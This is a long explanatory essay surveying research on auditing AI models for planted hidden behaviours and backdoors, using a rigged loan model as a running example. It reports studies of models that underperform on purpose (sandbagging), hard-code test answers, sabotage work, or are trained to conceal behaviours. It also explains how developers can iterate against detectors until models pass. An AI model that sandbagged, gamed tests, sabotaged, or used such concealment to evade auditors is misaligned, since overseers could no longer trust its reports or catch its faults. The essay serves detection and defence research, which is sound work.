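AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly because they start afresh each time, whereas people can play it only once because they then know the answer. In Anthropic's July 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent held hundreds of parallel conversations with each test model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

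AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, made it possible to compare many tools in this way. They made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in nearly every conversation, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, are rarer. The behaviour most like the firm's rule is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

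Two of the four copies learned the behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and two learned it from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all four not to confess to it, using a weaker method on one copy in each pair and a stronger method on the other. The document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts before this step and about 2 per cent after the stronger training.

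The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens while prompting the target and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each combination of target and configuration. Each of the 13 configurations was either ordinary chat alone or chat with one extra tool.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
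|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

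The three best tools need no access to the target's internals. In each, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the investigator reads all the results. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

The interpretability tools included a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

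| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of five interpretability tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Weaker | 0.9 points better |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

This is close to the test needed to show successful concealment, since the behaviours and tools stay the same and only the effort to hide the behaviours changes. When more effort went into hiding them, the interpretability tools went from useful to slightly harmful. On models trained on documents, the best black-box tool's success rate fell only from 86.6 to 82.6 per cent. Its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger training,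 no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. The firm would most naturally teach its rule with example decisions, so its loan model would probably resemble the harder groups.

An investigator can find a trigger without knowing where to look, as happened with the model that favours Anthropic's staff. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried introducing itself that way, noticed the warmer treatment, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training. None of the interpretability tools helped with this behaviour. The loan auditor could similarly have her model write a few thousand loan applications and count how often each two-digit ending appears in the amounts. If 17 came up much more often than 16 or 18, she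 would have a good lead.

### Evidence that investigators don't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the investigator often did not use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had a tool for making the target continue raw text, it never used that tool. This technique reliably exposes some of the behaviours when another model writes the prompts, but the investigator working alone succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs.

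A tool can also mislead the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations that an automated tester called Petri had already held with the target. The summaries raised the investigator's successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41 when the target was a model that defers to users who are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 when it was one that withholds information to protect animals. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them.

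The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It did better with a model that opposes AI regulation. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI policy, and the investigator succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one.

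A law that gives auditors access to a model's weights could therefore achieve little if the auditors don't know how to use them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve, and by late 2026 much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 were available as investigators.

### Better tools on the same targets

Honesty steering came last in AuditBench partly because of how the tool worked. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built a different version. They had an ordinary Llama model answer questions about its own failures, once honestly and once evasively, and fitted a direction v of length one that separates the two kinds of answer. During an audit they measure ρ = h·v for each token and leave the token alone if ρ is above a threshold m. If it is below, they replace the activations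 h with

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

which moves them to a typical honest value s. Because most tokens stay unchanged, the model keeps writing sensibly. On the document-trained models in AuditBench, investigators with this tool found the behaviour about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 40 per cent that Herbster and colleagues give for the original tool. Those are the easier half of the models, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on the others.

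Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models describe their own planted behaviours. They trained hundreds of models from one common ancestor, each with a behaviour they knew. Then they trained a single add-on, called an adapter, that makes each of these models state its behaviour when asked. Attached to the AuditBench models, which it had never seen, the adapter raised the investigator's success rate to 59 per cent. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53 per cent and the best interpretability tool 44. (The lead over black-box tools may be smaller than this, since Sheshadri and colleagues now put their best one at 58.0.)

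They also attached an adapter to a copy of the 2025 target that other researchers had built from Llama. With the adapter, the copy admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours, up from two, but it never said that it was trying to please reward models, which was the answer the human teams had to find.

The loan auditor would need the model the firm started from, and that model would have to be free of the hidden behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two of the behaviours in the starting model as well, the adapter reported them 8 and 10 per cent of the time, down from 22 and 26 per cent.

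### Models that underperform on purpose

A developer might also want to hide what a model can do. For example, if a government restricts models that are good at breaking into computers, a model that does badly on a test of that skill escapes the restriction. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports two games at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

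Each game had five models, two of which scored below their real ability unless the input contained a certain trigger. In the first game, the team that built the models made little effort to hide this. Auditors who could only query the models identified one of the two, became moderately suspicious of the second, and correctly cleared the other three.

In the second game, the builders tried hard and also gave some of the models harmless but odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. Three or four auditors had 160 working hours to read answers, try out prompts and run probes, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. To win, they had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for each model that sandbagged and at 50 per cent or less for each model that did not.

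| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one test of hacking skills | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors judged only Oak correctly. They wrote that Cedar was the only model they would deploy, because its wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. Prompting didn't expose sandbagging by raising scores as they had hoped, because models that weren't sandbagging improved just as much, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Yew was a copy of the model they had been using as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so they mistook its ordinary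 failures for deliberate ones.

The probes did better than the auditors realised. They gave clearly raised deception scores for Cedar across many tests, but they also responded to unusual behaviour in other models, and the auditors didn't trust the scores enough to change their minds.

The auditors exposed Cedar by training it repeatedly on one correctly worked answer from a test, after which its accuracy on the rest of the test rose sharply. They ran out of time to do this for the hacking test. Training Oak on other tests did not change its hacking score, so they wrongly became less suspicious of it. A later analysis showed that training on one worked hacking answer would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

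Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points, which is why Baobab stayed under suspicion. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removing it would show what a model can do, but it wouldn't help a regulator prove that the developer cheated.

Shenoy and colleagues' adapter later gave a weak signal of sandbagging on Cedar and Oak. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of its responses about them, compared with 15.8 per cent of its responses about AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

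### Training as a test

Training can also help find behaviours other than underperformance. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, but allow only a fraction p of the adjustable numbers to change. They score how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards, e(p), and compare it with the score when everything may change:

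R = e(p) / e(1)

A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should need fewer changes to show it everywhere, so its R should be higher than an honest model's. The fraction usually has to be between 3 and 25 per cent. If it is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour easily.

Kane and colleagues first built five pairs of models, each with one rigged model and one honest one. Ten attempts to talk the models into revealing themselves failed to distinguish the rigged models from the honest ones, but the training test did so in all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an honest model, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviour but didn't match it exactly. The researchers had picked those seven because the behaviour showed clearly in them, and they haven't yet compared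 the test with other methods in a realistic audit.

To use this method on the loan model, the auditor would train the model on examples in which applicants with no income get their loans, all for round amounts. If it learned to approve them much faster than a loan model with no hidden rule did, she would have reason to suspect that it already approves such people in some circumstances. She wouldn't need to know about the 17, but she would have to guess what the rule does and find a loan model without a hidden rule for comparison.

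### Larger models and stronger auditors

The most realistic game so far used versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than the targets in AuditBench. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two without that training. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using the settings of Anthropic's pre-release audits. A researcher who normally works on those audits then had two hours to review the results.

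He identified all five correctly. Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, including explicit statements that they meant to do harm, but it lost this evidence when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

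This task was easier than the one the bank's auditor faces, because Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs to hide. Their test also covered only behaviour and used no interpretability tools.

Stronger AI investigators create a new problem for auditing games because they may find the answer by inspecting the software around the target. A game could then credit an investigator with detecting a behaviour that it had not found by examining the target itself. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) gives the auditor's role to GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, and asks it to find flaws that researchers planted in medical prediction models. It can only submit patient data through a tool and read the predictions. The researchers made sure that flawed and clean models reply in the same form, even when a query fails. They also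 kept every query and read those that tried to look inside the tool.

### What a result in a game is worth

Auditors in these games usually know that something may be wrong, which makes them suspicious of everything. AuditBench can't measure this, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a test on models with nothing planted. An AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model instructed not to deny having a goal. The auditor concluded in only 8 per cent of cases that the model had no hidden behaviour, and it usually reported that the model's goal was to keep users engaged. When the model was given either of two other sets of instructions, the auditor cleared it about half the time.

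If one loan model in a hundred were rigged, an auditor who flagged every rigged model and half of the clean ones would accuse about 50 honest firms for each dishonest one.

The people who planted the behaviours also made less effort than a determined developer might. The rules of the UK games didn't allow anyone to train a model against the auditors' probes, although Bailey and colleagues had shown that such concealment is possible. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they added each behaviour in a short, narrow round of extra training, which tends to leave readable traces. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, notes that results can vary a lot with how a behaviour is planted, and that nobody knows how well they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

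For these reasons, auditors' failures in these games are better evidence about dishonest developers than their successes are. Skilled auditors spent 160 hours on five models and misjudged four of them, and they would probably do no better against a firm with more time and fewer rules. But a failure shows only the limits of the tools available at the time, as the later results on honesty steering demonstrate.

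The games also include few planted behaviours. A method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs has a one in twenty chance of catching three out of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an audit misses fewer than one planted behaviour in twenty, auditors would have to find 59 in a row, all as well hidden as the ones they expect to meet in practice.

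## Finding planted behaviour from the weights

Probes, steering and circuit analysis all examine a model while it runs, so they may miss the loan model's rule if none of the bank's test applications ends in 17. An auditor who could read the rule directly from the weights wouldn't need such an application.

Nobody can spot a planted behaviour just by looking at a billion weights, so an auditor needs an aid, such as an earlier version of the model, a collection of other models known to be rigged or clean, or an AI system that can work out what the weights do. None of these will catch every planted behaviour, because cryptographers have proved that some backdoors leave no detectable trace.

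### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Suppose the firm made its loan model by giving an existing language model extra training. The difference between the two versions then contains everything the firm added. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives another billion numbers, which are hardly easier to read, so Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), compared the two versions' activations on ordinary text instead. The method still runs the models, but it doesn't need the trigger. The vector they steered with was the average difference:

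δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

The researchers steered the model with δ and also inserted δ into a prompt that makes the model output words associated with a given activation. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

They gave these results to an AI investigator, which could also put five questions to both versions. The investigator identified the general subject of the extra training for 91 per cent of 33 models. Without the comparison, an investigator managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. On details, the investigator earned one of the two highest grades for 30 per cent of the models with the comparison and 1 per cent without it.

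Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If all the training examples share a theme, the model can reduce its errors by always being ready for that theme, even when it reads something unrelated. To test this, they replaced the part of the later model's activations that lies along δ with the earlier model's values:

h′ = h_after − ((h_after − h_before)·δ / ‖δ‖²) δ

The later model then did worse on the text it had been trained on. Two of the three models tested also did better on ordinary text, as one would expect if the theme had been hurting their performance on it.

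This explanation limits what the loan auditor can expect to find. All the firm's training examples are about loans, which the bank already knows. Only some of the examples carry the mark, so the ending 17 may contribute very little to δ. Minder and colleagues also found that the traces weaken as training becomes more varied, and that the broad training used to turn a raw language model into a chatbot leaves almost none.

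If the auditor can't get the version from just before the extra training, an older ancestor can work instead. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on models trained to believe false facts, using the raw model from before any chatbot training as the reference, and the investigator did about as well as before. So if the firm started from a public model, the bank can download that model itself and doesn't have to trust the firm's copy. But if the firm trained its model from scratch, or won't say what it started from, the bank has no earlier model to compare it with.

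### Detectors trained on known cases

An auditor who has no ancestor of the model can compare it with other people's models. The largest attempt was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a long series of competitions. For each one, the organisers trained a large set of models, typically half of them with backdoors. Teams received some of these models, labelled as backdoored or clean, built a detector, and submitted it for testing on models they had never seen.

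One simple detector reads nothing but the weights. If θ is the list of all the weights in a model, it estimates the probability of a backdoor as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b))

where w and b come from fitting the formula to the labelled models. To keep this manageable, the team that built it used only the 1,000 weights that best separated rigged models from clean ones. It could also subtract a reference model's weights from θ first, which shows how much a reference is worth:

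| Kind of model | AUROC with a reference model | AUROC without one |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, earlier round | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detectors, later round | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Game players, first round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game players, second round | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Language models that answer questions | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A reference helped in half of these rounds, but the labelled models accounted for most of the method's success. In the later round on object detectors, the method was no better than guessing, with or without a reference.

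A detector like this has to handle the many ways of writing down the same network. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list θ but not the model's answers. The units in a 16-unit layer can be ordered in about 20 trillion ways. Units mostly stay in the same places across models that started from the same pretrained weights, but not across models trained from different random starts. For one group of image classifiers trained from different random starts, sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On models with a common starting point, sorting usually made the detector worse because it threw away useful information.

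Weight analysis also did worse on larger models, which have more room for a backdoor made of many small changes. The most successful approach in the programme was trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It reached 0.93 on the later round of object detectors, and two teams using it scored a perfect 1.00 in the round on large language models.

That last result overstates how well the detectors work. The backdoors in that round had fixed phrases as both trigger and response, and the organisers had accepted only those that worked at least 95 per cent of the time. They later tried the best detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. Of the four detectors that had been perfect in the official test, the worst did about as well as guessing on these models. The same experiment on smaller question-answering models reduced the AUROC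 only slightly. Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in today's large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

In TrojAI, detectors also often flagged models that nobody had tampered with but that had learned shortcuts from their training data. An image classifier, for instance, can learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector could likewise flag a loan model that had learned the rule about 17 from one branch's old fees, even though nobody had planted the rule.

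The programme's experiments with interpretability tools show why reading the weights is attractive. Probes detected an active backdoor with an average AUROC of 0.935 at the best layer, but the researchers had to train them on inputs containing the trigger. They also trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a model whose trigger was the word "playfully", but couldn't identify a feature for the word even though they knew it was the trigger.

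### Microsoft's scanner

TrojAI's weight detectors need many models of the same kind as the suspect model, each labelled as rigged or clean. Nobody has hundreds of such versions of a commercial language model, so a tool that works on a single model would be much more practical. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presents the research behind such a scanner.

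TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* describes how the scanner looks for backdoors. A model with a backdoor tends to have memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor, and it can leak them. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the model's attention fixes on it and the model's output becomes less random. The scanner therefore collects text that the model produces, looks for recurring phrases, and checks whether any of them has these effects.

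*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Where the backdoor always produced the same response, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It did less well where the response varied, reconstructing a working trigger for most but not all of six models that write insecure code when triggered.

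These are good results on models of a realistic size, though 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner needs the model's weights and its tokeniser, the part that splits text into tokens, so a customer who can only query a model can't use it. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the scanner can't repair a model, so the main option is to discard a flagged one.

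The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The loan model's mark is a fixed pair of digits, which suits the scanner better, but "17" is so common in ordinary text that it might not stand out as a recurring phrase.

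Auditors may be able to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, computed from the weights alone, that ranks every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Both models have vocabularies of around 50,000 tokens, so luck can't explain this result.

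### A language model trained to read weights

A detector fitted to known backdoors may miss a new kind. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt tried to avoid this in *Weight Oracles* (October 2026) by training a detector without any examples of backdoors. Their "oracle" is a language model with 3 billion weights that takes another network's weights as input. A small trained layer converts each row of the target's weight tables into a form the language model can process like a word, with a label for the table it came from. The oracle then receives a question in plain English, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", and picks its answer from a short fixed list.

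They trained the oracle on about 4,400 small networks, many with harmless defects, such as units that never switch on or weights with random noise added. To test a suspect network, they asked the oracle 13 questions about anything unusual in the network's weights and added up how suspicious the answers were. One typical clean network scored −55.5 and one rigged network scored +93.5. But another rigged network, whose backdoor had barely changed the weights, scored −56.5 and passed as clean.

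The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 on 100 networks, half of which had a standard backdoor. At a threshold that caught 94 per cent of the backdoored networks, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the clean ones. Its AUROC fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, some of them designed to be hard to detect. The oracle is still useful there because it did reasonably well on every kind, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.89. A hand-made formula for detecting one typical trace scored 0.93 on the standard kind but only about 0.5 on two of the others.

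The main weakness is that the target networks were small, with about 2,000 weights each. A language model with 8 billion weights is 4 million times larger. Feeding in every row becomes impractical beyond a few million weights, and nobody has shown that a compressed version would keep the traces of a backdoor. The tests also used only single-token triggers.

### General-purpose AI models as readers

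In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, without special training for the task, could look at a small network's raw weights and name the game the network had been trained to play. Several groups soon tested what such a model is doing when it reads weights.

Claude Opus 5.5 reads weights partly by guessing from experience. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave it the weights of image classifiers, each with about 125,000 weights, but no tools. Its arithmetic was often good. It correctly worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures, it found that the outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus 5.5 still found the two groups in their new places, but every class name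 it gave was wrong because it was relying on the usual order. It also described a highly accurate classifier of satellite images as one for animal photos.

This kind of error is bad in an audit. Loan models usually weigh income and employment, so such a reader might report that the loan model being audited does too.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, studied a problem closer to the bank's. They trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should review, and planted flaws through the training data. Opus 5.5 received the weights and the four rules the networks were meant to follow. It identified the broken rule in all 15 networks that ignored a rule or had a threshold in the wrong place. Three other networks had a hidden trigger much like the firm's, which made them wrongly let certain requests through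 if a volume on the form was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Opus 5.5 found the trigger in one of these three networks.

It also had trouble with healthy networks. It cleared two of the five on its own, and a third only tentatively when the researchers pressed it for a verdict. It raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Simple statistics, chosen by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect, found the same 15 flaws and none of the triggers.

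In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) separated a model's ability to read weights from its ability to compute with them. They trained networks to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage and planted relationships for GPT-6 Astra to find, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra found the relationship every time in networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at around 3,500, where it wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. With a tool for running calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted.

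In 12 of those 39 successful attempts, Astra could query the network but not see its weights, and it did just as well. Liu and Yang conclude that access to the weights "added nothing measurable". They also trained a network on records that left out deaths among older women farmers, about 4 per cent of the patients. Astra found the affected group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without.

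This doesn't mean that queries will always be enough for a regulator. The planted relationships were smooth or affected many patients, so a well-planned set of queries was bound to run into them, but it could miss a narrow trigger. In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, Opus 5.5 found one of the three triggers when it read the networks' weights, and a different one when it could query the networks instead. The reason to demand weights is to find behaviours like these, but so far AI readers haven't found them reliably with either weights or queries.

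Models that read weights are improving fast, though. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested Astra on 1,461 problems that involved analysing, repairing or building small networks. It solved 83 per cent of them, including all 448 whose answer followed from the weights alone. Nearly all its failures involved trained networks, and most of those problems also depended on how the network behaves on real data that Astra hadn't seen, as is usual in an audit. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest problems. Such models can also write weights directly, so they could add a behaviour to a network without any training examples of it.

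### What a flag is worth

Clean models matter so much because most models are presumably clean. Take the oracle's figures, 94 per cent detection and 20 per cent false alarms, and suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, 100 are rigged and the oracle flags 94 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

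94 / (94 + 1,980) ≈ 4.5%

A bank that rejected every flagged model would turn away about 21 honest firms for each dishonest one. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 20 per cent to just under 1 per cent for half of all flags to be correct at the same detection rate.

More tests can help if they make different mistakes. A flag from the oracle multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.94 / 0.20, or 4.7. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, flags from three independent tests of this quality would bring the probability to about 51 per cent. In practice the tests wouldn't be fully independent, since they could all flag a model that has no backdoor but has an odd training history.

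A pass is more informative, at least in theory. Of the 7,926 models that the oracle passes, six are rigged, so the risk falls from one in 100 to about one in 1,300. But this assumes that the oracle would catch 94 per cent of the backdoors that the bank might meet, and that figure comes from a standard kind of backdoor whose makers did nothing to hide it.

A developer who has the detector can run it on his own model and change the model until it passes. Suppose each new version has an independent 6 per cent chance of passing. After a dozen versions, the chance that at least one has passed is slightly better than even. If this lowers the detection rate to 50 per cent, only 2.5 per cent of flagged models have a backdoor. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the detector would flag backdoored and clean models equally often, so a flag would be no evidence of a backdoor.

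*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that a detector based on a weight statistic identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of 16 when the developer knew the detector. Those 16 backdoors worked as well as the ordinary ones. In eight of the 16 models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, though no longer overall, so an auditor who combined the evidence differently might have found it.

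Auditors can keep some detectors private, as with probes, change them often, and limit how many versions of a model a developer may submit. Reese and colleagues also suggest using weight analysis as a quick screen and then searching the flagged models for a trigger. The screen gives only a probability. The search is slower, but if it finds a trigger, the bank can add it to a test application to see what happens and look for it in past loans.

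## What malware analysts learned about disguised programs

AI auditors have only fairly recently had to deal with developers who can run the detector on their own models and keep changing the models until they pass. Antivirus companies have had the same problem for about forty years, because people who write malware (software meant to do harm) can get antivirus products too. Malware analysts have never solved the problem completely, but they have learned which kinds of disguise take the most effort to deal with.

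### Cohen's proof

In November 1983, Fred Cohen thought of an experiment for a weekly computer security seminar, using a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. A colleague suggested the name "virus". *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes five trials on a shared computer. In each trial, the virus gave Cohen full control of the system in less than an hour. The administrators then banned further experiments, including some that would have helped them trace a virus.

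Cohen also proved that nobody can write a program that always tells viruses from other programs. Suppose somebody has such a detector, D. We can then write a program P that runs D on P's own code and does the opposite of what D predicts:

If D(P) = "virus", P infects nothing, so it isn't a virus.

If D(P) = "harmless", P infects another program, so it is a virus.

D is wrong either way, so no detector can be perfect. Watching what programs do instead of reading their code doesn't solve the problem. Cohen points out that a virus may act only on particular inputs, and that recognising those inputs is as hard as recognising the virus.

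This argument is closely related to Rice's theorem, and neither covers the loan model, which can't run a detector inside itself. The firm could imitate P from the outside by running the auditor's tests on every draft, but it would need a draft that passes and still favours amounts ending in 17, and Cohen's theorem doesn't guarantee that such a draft exists.

The theorem rules out only perfect detectors, and useful ones exist. Cohen observed that one can build a detector for any particular virus, and a virus that gets past any particular detector. Later researchers found exceptions to the first claim, viruses for which even a dedicated detector must sometimes be wrong. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses, and antivirus companies do this. *Large Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* describes a classifier for files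 that turn up on only one computer. It caught 92 per cent of the malicious files in its test and wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Most of the malicious files were heavily disguised, and the classifier did not try to undo the disguise.

### What each defence cost

The simplest defence is to search files for known patterns. If a virus marks every file it infects with the same line of text, a scanner can refuse to run any file that contains the line. The virus's author can then change the mark in a minute, while the defender has to find the new version and send a new pattern to every customer. Once authors had automated these changes, each copy of a program could look different.

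Analysts still use pattern matching because it is fast. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues report in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, receives over 680,000 new samples a day. Some are repackaged versions of old programs. Nobody can study so many files closely, so even a crude disguise can work.

A more thorough method, static analysis, works out what a program would do without running it. The tool reconstructs the order in which the instructions could run and looks for harmful behaviour, such as a program copying itself, however that behaviour is coded. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) showed that disguise can also defeat advanced tools of this kind. The disguise increased the size of the code by 237 per cent on average and made programs that do a lot of calculation take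 about 50 per cent longer to run, but it did not noticeably slow web browsers.

This matters little to malware authors, because their programs run on other people's computers. It would matter more to the loan firm, because a language model three times the usual size is expensive to run, and the bank could compare its costs with those of other lenders.

Running the program undoes most of these disguises. The computer must eventually carry out the real instructions, however they were scrambled, and an analyst can record them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where the program can do no damage. Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues (2016) make the same point about data in *Protecting Software through Obfuscation*, a survey of disguises and the tools that undo them. A film player may store its secret key in scrambled form, but it has to reconstruct the key in memory before it can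 decrypt a film.

Sandboxes, though, need much more computing than a pattern search. A sandbox may also differ from the computer the malware was written to attack, and some malware does nothing harmful when it detects signs of a test. However, a program that waits for exactly the right conditions will miss some of its intended victims.

The defender's main difficulty is that one run shows only what the program does on one input. Analysts sometimes run the program twice, with one input that triggers a certain feature and one that doesn't, and compare the recordings. This resembles the patching experiment with loans of 20,017 and 20,000, and both require knowing which inputs to try.

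Software analysts can also trigger a program's hidden behaviour themselves. A program that starts deleting files on a certain date compares today's date with a stored one, then takes one of two paths. An analyst who finds that comparison can force the program down the other path and watch it delete files before the date arrives. A neural network may not have a single point where it chooses between two paths. An auditor can switch features on by hand, but she can't list every path through the model and try each one.

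When the automatic tools fail, a person can take the program apart by hand, which is called reverse engineering. Schrittwieser and colleagues conclude that a patient analyst can break any disguise that consists only of software. They cite the copy protection on DVDs, the internals of Skype and the Dropbox client, all of which outsiders worked out despite the makers' efforts. They base this conclusion on published cases and their own judgement, without a proof. If they are right, disguise mostly delays analysts, so it works best against defenders who have little time for each file.

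### Programs that nobody can classify

Even with all these methods, analysts never determine whether most software is malicious. Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, in *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, tracked about three million downloads on more than a million computers in 2014. Two years later, 83 per cent of the files were still unclassified. Nearly all of these unclassified files were rare, but 69 per cent of the computers had run at least one.

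Defenders can limit what an unknown program may do. Cohen considered limits ranging from complete isolation to a rule that makes a file unusable after it has been shared too many times. These limits apply to every unknown program whatever its code looks like, so disguising a program doesn't help its author get around them. But they also make the system less useful. Tracking exactly which data has influenced which file takes too much computing, so real systems use estimates, and cautious estimates block harmless work. Cohen expected such systems to become more isolated over time.

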